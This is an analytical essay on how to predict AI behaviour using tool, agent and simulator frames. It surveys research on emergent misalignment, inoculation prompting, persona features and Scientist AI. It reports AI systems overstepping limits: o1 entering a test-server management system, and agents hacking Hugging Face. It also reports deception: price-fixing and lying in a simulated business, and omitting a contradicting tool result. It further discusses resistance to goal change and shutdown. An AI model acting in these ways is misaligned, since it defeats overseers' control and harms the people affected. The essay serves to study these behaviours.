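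The economic pressure comes partly from speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, faster software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so a competitor gains more by removing that person.

People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and humans contributed mainly by preparing openings. Gwern adds that customers usually want the result itself rather than advice about it, as when people use Google Maps because they want to get somewhere.

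The argument about capability begins with the claim that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to just answer questions, and that it will do better whenever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

A learner that chooses its own data can learn much faster. For example, a learner might have to find a hidden boundary on a line from 0 to 1, where each test shows whether a point lies to the left or right of the boundary. If it always tests the middle of the remaining interval, it can locate the boundary to within 0.001 in 10 tests, because each test halves the interval. With random points, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. In some tasks, random data contain almost nothing worth learning from. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements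 will not show how to grip one.

Gwern finds such choices at every level of a modern AI system. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. Other programs can choose its training examples and its design. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

These examples use the word "action" very broadly. Translation software that focuses on one word of a sentence has made a choice in Gwern's sense, but it is still a tool, and asking what it is trying to achieve in the world doesn't help predict what it will do. The same is true of a program that picks training images. Only the last kind of case, where a system learns from how its actions affect an environment, gives much reason to switch to the agent frame.

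The history of language models since then supports part of the argument. Most of these models' knowledge came from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no choice of actions. Gwern called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but defended it as the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers have roughly followed this division, using prediction for general knowledge and reinforcement learning for carrying out tasks. The economic forecast that customers would prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse has held up well in software.

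### Three routes from tool to agent

Tools can turn into agents in several ways, which differ in where the goal comes from and how easily someone can change it.

The easiest way to turn a tool into an agent is to put it inside a loop. An ordinary program gives a language model a goal and a list of commands. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The loop replaces Karnofsky's display step with an execution step without changing the model.

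*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) documented 67 agent products and open-source systems available at the end of 2024. About half had first appeared in the second half of that year, and companies had made 49 of them. Most consisted of a general model with added software for planning, memory and the use of other programs. The index included systems that showed some combination of four traits: reaching a goal without exact instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, acting as if pursuing an objective, and making and following long plans. It excluded many customer-service products that companies describe as agentic because they did not meet these criteria. The index therefore shows that people were building more agents, but not what share of AI products were agents.

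A tool may even recommend its own use as an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical owner who asks a planning tool for the best plan they can carry out with the resources available. The most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can recommend this without wanting anything, just as a route planner can recommend a toll road.

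Developers also train models to be autonomous. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they do this because users want it and it makes business sense. Such training should have effects that a loop alone does not. If a developer has rewarded a model for persisting after failures, it will probably persist even when no instructions mention persistence. Taking the model out of the loop would not remove that habit.

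People worry most that AI systems will come to pursue goals without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website that AI systems become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI tested in 2024. In one hacking exercise, the server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that managed the test servers and started a new copy of the broken server with a command that revealed the answer.

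This is good evidence that o1 would look for another way to reach its target when the intended one was blocked, as the agent frame predicts. But the testers had asked for that answer, so the example does not show that a goal arose unsought. It is also partly a result of deliberate training, since OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard problems. Evidence of an unsought goal would be a system pursuing something that was not in its instructions and that its designers had not asked for.

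*The Resource Frame* accepts that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour, and that training on human writing can too, because that writing is full of people who seek power and want to stay alive. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices about training and design that developers could make differently. In animals, by contrast, every ability evolved because it served survival and reproduction. The distinction matters more for fixing the problem than for predicting an existing system, which requires knowing only whether developers made the choices that lead to agency.

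### Systems made of many parts

An AI system might consist of one model that proposes plans, another that criticises them, and several that carry out the approved steps. Drexler argues that even perfectly rational components don't necessarily add up to one large agent, though people often assume they do. There is no standard way to combine several utility functions into one, and rational agents with different goals can end up with an outcome they all wanted to avoid. Treating the planner and critic as a single agent also leaves out the possibility that someone outside the system could ask the critic about the planner's proposal.

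Drexler also thinks designers can prevent the components from working together against their users. A component that remembers nothing and always gives the same output for the same input cannot negotiate with other components or adapt its behaviour to serve those components' purposes.

This is a sound reply to the claim that combining capable parts must produce a single goal, but the agent frame could still predict how the combined system behaves. A company's employees want different things and its departments compete over budgets, but the prediction that the company will try to stay in business is usually right. A group of AI services could be similarly predictable if whoever assembled it kept the combinations that raised profits. Drexler himself warns that services could be assembled into an agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge from them unintentionally.

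Drexler also sets out to prove less than a forecaster needs. *The Resource Frame* states that its case requires only that some ways of building highly capable AI keep it bounded and steerable, but forecasting AI behaviour depends on knowing which designs people will choose. Gwern's argument about competition is more informative on that question, even if Drexler is right about what could be built.

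### What designers wanted, and which frame helps

WillPetillo (2025) suggests in *Simulators vs Agents* that real systems mix the properties of tools, agents and simulators in proportions that depend on how developers trained them. Comparing systems built for different purposes supports this.

| System | What designers want from it | What the tool frame predicts | What the agent frame adds |
|---|---|---|---|
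| Weather or protein model | An accurate forecast or structure | An answer whenever someone runs it | Almost nothing |
| Recommender | Users who stay interested | Suggestions that suit the company's business | Suggestions that raise the measured score, even if they do not suit the company |
| Text predictor | Likely continuations | Some continuation of any text | Little about the predictor itself |
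| Game player | Wins | A game when someone starts one | Strong play in unfamiliar positions |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Finished work within set limits | Work on the assigned task by permitted means | Ways round obstacles, possibly including the limits |

A weather model can only turn one set of numbers into another. Describing it as an agent that wants only to be accurate would wrongly suggest that it might gather better measurements or try to make the weather easier to predict. Its mistakes are also easier to understand from its training data than from any goal.

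Recommenders are a harder case. Gwern reports that YouTube moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to using reinforcement learning. A program that only predicts takes viewers' habits as they are, but training that rewards what viewers do after a recommendation can reinforce suggestions that change their habits, whether or not anyone at the company intended this. The agent frame predicts this result if one treats the measured score as the goal. Drexler's essay describes recommenders as doing what developers selected them to do. This tool frame also predicts the result, but only if one infers the system's function from the score and not from the company's account of its purpose. The two frames then make nearly the same predictions.

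Knowing that a text predictor's function is to continue text rules out almost nothing about what it will write. Any goals in its output may belong to a simulated character, which the tool frame has no terms to describe.

For game-playing programs, the two frames are useful for different questions. The agent frame predicts that AlphaGo will find strong moves in positions it has never seen. The tool frame correctly predicts that the program will sit idle until someone starts it, rather than try to arrange more games. *The Resource Frame* points out that training a system to win does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

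Both frames help predict what a coding agent will do. The request and the permissions largely determine which project it works on, so the tool frame predicts that well. The agent frame better predicts that it will try something else when a step fails. The difference between the frames matters most when the easiest way forward breaks a rule that the user took for granted. Someone who relied on the intended uses of OpenAI's agents would not have expected them to spend days hacking Hugging Face. Someone using the agent frame could have expected this general kind of trouble, but would have needed to know the agents' task and access to predict anything specific.

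The designers' intention predicts a system's behavior well when the system has few available actions and its training rewards exactly what the designers want. It predicts behavior less well as the number of available actions grows and as the reward becomes a less accurate measure of what they want.

### An attempt to build a non-agent

Most tools are not agents because nobody had a reason to make them agents. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a very capable system deliberately designed not to be an agent. It would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

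The design has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data and assigns each a probability. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(answer | question, theory) × *P*(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose someone asks whether a planned experiment will cause harm. A theory with a probability of 70% gives a 1% chance of harm, and a rival theory with a probability of 30% gives a 40% chance. The answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 13%. A system that used only its favourite theory would have reported 1%.

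Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a guardrail. Another AI system, which may be an agent, proposes an action, and the guardrail blocks the action if the probability of harm exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 5%, it would block the experiment.

Scientist AI is supposed to explain why people write what they do, whereas an ordinary language model learns to produce similar writing. If a politician writes that a policy succeeded, the possible explanations include that it did succeed and that the politician wanted votes. By working out such explanations, Scientist AI could learn about people's goals without adopting them.

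The main reason to expect the system to remain a non-agent is that its training target doesn't include preferences about outcomes. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and a starting set of assumptions, and training doesn't reward the system for what people do with its answer. This is a more careful version of Karnofsky's tool, because the calculation itself is designed not to favour any outcome.

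Yudkowsky had already questioned this kind of plan in a passage that Karnofsky quoted in 2012. He argued that an AI that only answers questions still needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it must choose what to learn and which of many possible answers to consider. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it failed to explain why ordinary software can do powerful searches without becoming an agent. Both have a point. A scientist who can't examine every theory must choose which to consider, and training a system to make such choices well means training it to pursue something. But the goal could be as narrow as reducing uncertainty about one question within an hour, using a fixed amount of computing power.

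Predictions can also affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training that scores forecasts against later events might then favour forecasts that make themselves come true. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. But as a reader of Karnofsky's argument pointed out, a prediction can depend on whether it assumes that people carry out a plan, that the program recommends it, or something else. And once people have seen the forecast, nobody can directly check what would have happened if they hadn't.

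A real network would also only approximate the correct probabilities. The proof that an ideal system has no room for preferences does not cover errors in that approximation, which could in principle lean in a consistent direction.

Someone could build an agent with even a perfect Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which available action is most likely to achieve their goal and having another program carry out the answer. Scientist AI itself would still be a non-agent, and the tool frame would still predict its answers. But the agent frame would better predict what the combined system does, with the goal taken from the person who wrote the question.

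### Goals borrowed from a user

Many AI products fall between pure question-answerers and systems with fixed goals of their own. Rohin Shah described an assistant that pursues a goal only because its user does, and that changes goals when the user does. He thought it misleading to say that such an assistant had been directed at the user's original goal, because it had been directed at whatever the user was trying to do.

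Borrowing a goal from a user changes which subgoals one should expect an assistant to have. Omohundro and Bostrom gave a reason for an agent to resist changes to its goal, but that reason does not apply to an assistant with a borrowed goal when its user changes their mind. Shah added that an assistant unsure of what its user wants may also lack the usual reason to avoid being switched off, because the user's decision to switch it off is evidence about what they want. It might still acquire money or computing power if it had learned that the user would want it to.

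Others in the discussion asked whether a trained system would follow a user's change of mind. If a network is trained to imitate someone pursuing one goal and the training then stops, it may well continue with that goal after the person moves on to another, unless it also learned how the person decides to switch. Shah agreed, and explained that the point concerned a system that keeps learning from its user. A network that is no longer being trained could partly adapt by reading new instructions, as today's assistants do, but how far it follows them depends on what it learned in training.

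We can still use the agent frame to make fairly detailed predictions about an assistant that borrows its goal from the user. If a user asks it to book the cheapest flight to Oslo, we can expect it to compare airlines and try another website when the first one fails. But the best way to predict what it will do tomorrow is to find out what the user will want tomorrow. If the user cancels the trip halfway through the booking, an assistant that has only borrowed the goal will stop, while one that has made the booking its own goal has a reason to finish it.

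## The simulator frame for language models

The same language model can write as a travel agent looking for the cheapest flight to Oslo or as a swindler trying to get the traveller's card number. Knowing which character is speaking and what such a person would plausibly say next helps more in predicting either one than asking what the model wants, which doesn't help much.

### Authors, physics and role play

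*Language Models as Agent Models* (Jacob Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can represent goals even though it learns only from text. People write for a purpose, so a model can predict the next word better if it can infer from the preceding text what the writer probably believes and wants. These inferences affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

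In the same year, a researcher using the name janus compared language models to the laws of physics in an essay called "Simulators". The laws of physics govern a commuter running for a train, but they do not have the commuter's goal of catching it. Likewise, a model trained only to predict text can produce a character with any goal without having that goal itself. The characters can be stupid or clever, up to the limit of the model's own ability.

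The essay rejects the idea that a base model is an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent would have a reason to steer a story towards text that is easy to predict, such as somebody counting upwards. janus expected base models not to do this, because they learn from text that already exists. Their predictions during training don't change the text they have to predict next, so training cannot reward them for steering it.

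Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They distinguish the simulator, which is the network plus the software that draws words from it, from the characters it produces. They argue that a chatbot that threatens a user is playing a kind of character found in its training text, and that it is "role-play all the way down", with no truer self underneath. But they say that once a character can send email, it makes little practical difference whether it has a goal or only plays at having one.

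### The persona selection model

The most detailed version of the idea is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one of its examples, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model has David write her a lukewarm reference. Producing this continuation requires some representation of what each character knows and wants.

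Researchers have made a base model act as a crude assistant by giving it the text of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was helpful, followed by a new question, and letting it continue. Marks and colleagues think that post-training does much the same thing more thoroughly. According to the persona selection model, pre-training (the initial training on text) teaches the network many characters and how common each one is. Post-training then works like evidence about one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. Each training example shifts weight toward versions of the Assistant who would have given that answer. This leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation so far narrows further.

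This yields a rule for predicting what a model will learn from an example. Training it to answer a prompt *x* with *y* should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, in other ways too. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to keep its instructions secret could train it to reply "I have no instructions" or "I can't share my instructions". Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the rule predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

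In its strictest form, the rule is Bayes' theorem:

*P*(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, character) × *P*(character).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training the network gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. These programmers would put a security hole into a given piece of code 1%, 20% and 80% of the time. After one training example with a security hole, the probabilities become 26%, 51% and 23%. After two, they are 1%, 36% and 63%. The malicious programmer overtakes the other two because the examples fit that character best.

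Marks and colleagues think this strict version is probably too strong. They allow that post-training can teach skills that no character had before, such as the exact format for calling another program, and that the network can stop playing a character. For example, when a user's whole message was the placeholder "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 responded as if it were continuing a computer script. When a model makes mistakes unlike a human's, Marks and colleagues attribute them to the network playing the character badly. The next section returns to this explanation.

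### Training on bad code

The best-known test case is a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the problem. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and talked of harming people. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

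They also trained models on two comparison sets. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So the effect depended both on the code being insecure and on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

The tool frame would lead us to expect a worse coding tool, and thinking in terms of learned habits would lead us to expect more security holes, but neither would lead us to expect praise for Nazis. The persona rule predicts that praise better, since someone who secretly sabotages a user's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. It also accounts for why a model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

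Later studies show that the effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models from more than one company. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, the figure was at most 0.5%.

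In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. This makes sense if absurd advice suggests that the writer is joking, while subtle errors suggest that the writer means harm. Models trained on the absurd answers did give more satirical replies.

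Some of the results fit the simulator frame less well. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became broadly misaligned. Someone with that taste might be eccentric or might be trying to annoy people, but few readers would have guessed that such a person is also likely to wish humanity harm.

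### Would the opposite result have counted against it?

Marks and colleagues published their account a year after the discovery of emergent misalignment, which had helped persuade people of the persona view. One reader of their post objected that the view would have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained rather than malicious, so if the fine-tuned model had merely become careless, a supporter of the persona view could have said that this was to be expected.

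Whether the objection works depends on the middle term of Bayes' theorem. In the invented numbers above, the malicious programmer was four times as likely as the careless one to leave a security hole. If both were equally likely to leave one, the probability of the malicious programmer could never rise above 10%, however many examples the network saw.

A defender replied that the training answers do not look like ordinary carelessness. Each one fills in a few missing lines of a program and always introduces a security hole. One answer passes data submitted through a health app to a Python function whose documentation warns, in a large red box, against using it on untrusted data. The reply is reasonable, but it came from inspecting the data after everyone knew the result. The critic did concede that the bird names result would have been harder to explain away if it had gone the other way.

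The rule can therefore explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result, but explaining a result afterward is weaker evidence than predicting it. The rule would be easier to test if people wrote down their guesses about the character before each experiment.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

The rule suggests a way to prevent the effect. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer will supply it, so the answer no longer suggests malice. In October 2025, two groups described a technique based on this, called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training, then leave it out when people use the model.

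Tan and colleagues first tried the method on harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half, the model reliably used French.

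They then added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, examples of cheating on tests, and the unusual tastes. Misalignment fell sharply in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An instruction of similar length and style that did not mention any fault in the code did not have this effect, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

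After seeing this result, Tan and colleagues suggested that the instruction accounts for the malice in the training data, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. But they also tested this explanation with a new experiment. They taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

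Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before fine-tuning, the better it works as an inoculation. A developer can therefore test several instructions on the model before fine-tuning it and choose the one that brings out the behaviour most strongly.

This is good evidence that what a model learns from an answer depends on how much the prompt already accounts for it, but weaker evidence that the model is choosing among characters. Inoculation also works on writing in capital letters, which is little indication of character, and Tan and colleagues explain the effect without mentioning characters. When the model already expects an answer, training has less to correct and so changes the model less.

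### Characters that appear only in some settings

Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the emergently misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal on their test questions. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that the bad character can still appear in certain settings after remedies like this.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

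Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced larger effects. After training on a mix with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as a piece of Python text, as in the coding examples. Some misalignment of this kind remained even when a model trained on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 helpful conversations. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code, which had looked safe in the original study, also gave misaligned answers when the question resembled the training prompts.

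The persona selection model allows for this, since it leaves a range of possible Assistants and the conversation determines which one appears. But this flexibility makes the model harder to use. To predict the answers about fishing trips, one would have to know that the training data contained examples involving poisoned fish.

Inoculated models are harder for the simulator frame to explain. Dubiński and colleagues could trigger misaligned behaviour in them with instructions similar in form to the inoculation, even ones with the opposite meaning. A person told to be good would not take it as a cue to be evil. The wording used in training seems to predict these models' behaviour better than the character it describes.

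### Persona features inside the network

If fine-tuning brings out a character that the network had already learned, the network's internal activity should contain some trace of it. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates that activity into many patterns, called features. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. The researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then artificially strengthened each one to see whether it changed the model's behaviour.

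Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Across the models they examined, its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest.

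The feature also provided an early sign of misalignment. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still passed every misalignment test. The model began to fail those tests at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This forecast came from measuring activity inside the network, and the idea of a persona helped interpret the measurement.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening a single feature made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, nearly double the highest rate they had reached by fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the features they had selected as promising produced misaligned answers when strengthened, but features picked at random almost never did.

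To test where the characters come from, they then searched a million web pages for those that most activated these features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and much mockery. Models fine-tuned on these pages mostly became incoherent rather than misaligned, even when each page was matched with a suitable question and its formatting tidied up. But when another AI model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, training on these produced up to 10% misaligned answers. Questions and answers inspired by random pages produced about 4% in the same model.

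This counts against a simple version of the persona view, in which training on text about villains is enough to turn the Assistant into one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the Assistant's role, and that examples in the Assistant's usual style do this more efficiently. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the AI-written phrasing caused the difference.

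*The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model's behaviour matches its usual Assistant character. Movement along this direction away from the Assistant predicts when the model will start to behave strangely or harmfully. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

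Marks and colleagues warn that all this evidence may be biased in their favour, because features that post-training reuses may be easier for people to interpret than features that it creates. If so, researchers could overlook the new ones. The methods add to this bias. Wang and colleagues built their list of features from pre-training text, and Vetter and colleagues note that their own comparison can find only features that existed before fine-tuning. One study that looked for new features found that they made up less than 1% of the total, but even a small number of features could matter a great deal.

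### Where the agency lies

Even if the Assistant is a character, that character may not account for everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe several views of where goal-directed behaviour comes from.

On the "operating system" view, all of a language model's agency comes from the characters it simulates. The network runs these characters as a computer runs programs, and has no aims of its own. Post-training may add something simple, such as a filter for sexual content, but it doesn't add a new agent.

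At the other extreme, the "shoggoth" view is that the network has alien goals of its own and the Assistant is a mask it wears. The view is named after a monster from horror fiction, which wears a friendly mask in a drawing popular among AI researchers.

The "router" view, which lies in between, is that training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses which character to show. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, for example, it might learn to change characters until one holds the user's attention. The whole system would then act as if it wanted attention, even if none of its characters did.

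| View | Where the goals are | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | In the characters | Anyone who fully understood the Assistant would rarely be surprised. Outside conversations, the network continues text much as a base model would. |
| Router | In the characters, and in the choice between them | Every reply fits some character, but the changes between characters serve whatever training rewarded. The choice may become erratic in unfamiliar situations. |
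| Shoggoth | In the network | In unusual situations, the network may drop the Assistant and pursue a goal that no character would have. |

Marks and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that can play two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, while Bob's knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or switch to Bob, who doesn't know about them. The answers would be the same, but a tool that checks the network's internal activity for signs of lying would probably find them only when the model plays Alice.

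A second character might also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, and might distort the part for its own purposes. Or the network might be generating a story in which a helpful AI gradually turns bad. In that case, even a perfect understanding of the Assistant's present character would not be enough to predict its later behavior.

What models write outside conversations is some evidence against a strong shoggoth view. Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a data file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. If the network had strong goals of its own, one might expect to see signs of them here, but it behaved much like a base model.

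### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues also found a case in which the Assistant's preferences appeared when the Assistant was not speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the task is to calculate the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and if tails, to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just before the user gives the result.

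Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Earlier tests had shown that the dice problem was among its most preferred tasks and the poisoning among its least preferred. (A later section looks at how well such preferences predict behaviour.)

To check that Claude wasn't just favoring the word "heads", they paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five that Claude tended to avoid, and put the preferred task on heads in one version and on tails in the other. Across these 50 variants, Claude gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. The base model from which Anthropic made Claude usually stayed close to 50%.

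A pure text predictor would not favour either side of a fair coin, so post-training must have done more than teach the network how the Assistant talks. As further evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside any conversation.

It is much less clear which of the views this favours. Someone who holds the shoggoth view can say the network itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. Someone who holds the operating system view can say the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters, including the user. Or the network may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues think none of their observations does much to settle the matter. Telling the views apart would require a case where the network brings about something the Assistant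 does *not* want.

### The goals move to the character

If the Assistant is a character with goals, predicting it means applying the agent frame to the character. The simulator frame therefore doesn't show that language models have no goals to worry about, as people sometimes assume. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise its profits. It fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. In a real business, this would have cost customers and suppliers money whether the goal belonged to the network or to a character it was playing.

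The two frames still differ on which goals to expect and how a system will pursue them. An agent that cared only about profit would use whatever method worked best, whereas a model playing a character will use methods that sort of person would think of, and may stop where that person would. So the simulator frame predicts that a model playing a scrupulous shopkeeper will make less money than it could, and that one playing a ruthless tycoon will behave badly in the ways such tycoons do in novels and business news.

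The simulator frame can also explain goals that would otherwise be puzzling. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. It is very hard to see how training Claude to be a good assistant could have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but someone writing a story about an AI with a secret goal would plausibly choose them because they are a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world.

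### More reinforcement learning

Networks can learn to pursue goals without any characters to draw on. Some programs learn chess or Go entirely by playing against themselves, without training on any text about people who want to win. With enough reinforcement learning, a language model might therefore develop goal-directed behaviour that depends little on the characters in its pre-training data.

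Marks and colleagues give two reasons why this may not have happened yet. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has. The evidence on this is mixed. One study found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar codes and ciphers in post-training, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The second reason is that when a network already contains detailed models of people pursuing goals, training can adapt these more easily than it can build something new. They compare this to the way evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

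Some experiments with reinforcement learning fit this account. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. A reward is only a number, which carries much less information than an example of how a villain talks. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes described it as another character, such as one with a "bad boy persona". The reward seems to have selected a character that was already in the model. But the training was fairly short and used questions that a human character could easily answer.

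Both reasons weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning and set tasks further from anything people have written about. A system that runs hundreds of factories from their sensor readings would have few human characters to imitate. But training data now includes text about earlier AI assistants, so new models also have a growing number of AI characters to imitate.

Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account remained as good a guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they did not measure this. One reader of their post expected training to gradually distort the existing Assistant until it was unrecognisable, rather than switch to a new character. Early on, for example, the Assistant might still call itself honest but stop counting convenient half-truths as lies. People who predicted its behaviour by asking what an honest assistant would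 do would then be wrong more and more often, and would have to ask what its training had rewarded instead.

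## Predicting from mechanism and training

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. We wouldn't predict this by treating the model as an agent that wants to be understood, or as a helpful character. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) traced the problem to faulty training data. Some examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach a model to look for hints of the user's first language and reply in it.

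There are three ways to predict a fault like this without mentioning goals. One is to look for regularities in the system's inputs and outputs. One Russian reply followed a message that mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, so vodka was not the cue. The second is to look inside the network, where activity representing the foreign language appeared well before the reply began. The third is to ask what behaviour the training made more likely. Anyone who had noticed the faulty pairs could have predicted the problem before running the model.

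These methods need different kinds of access. Anyone who can use a system can look for regularities, but only people with a copy of the network can study its internal activity. Predicting from training requires knowing what the developers trained the system to do, and sometimes what data they used.

### Tracing one answer through the network

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a case that looked like deception. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. They told the model that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

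To find out why, they estimated how much each of the network's features contributed to the answer. The network had already computed the sum while processing the question, which activated features for "ends with 91". When the network generated its reply, these features outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's output. A set of connected parts that carries out a step like this is called a circuit.

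If the model reports its own answer because it has already calculated one, as the circuit suggests, it should report the tool's answer when the problem is too hard to solve without the tool. A suspicious user who thinks the model is deceiving them for some purpose might expect it to misreport the tool's answer on hard problems too.

### What text prediction does to a cipher

The best-known prediction from training needed no access to the network. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that people should work out a language model's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it was trained to solve. The paper borrowed this approach from cognitive science and illustrated it with Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later. One would expect nutcrackers to have good spatial memory, and they do better on spatial memory tests than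 scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds.

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where its likelihood should make no difference.

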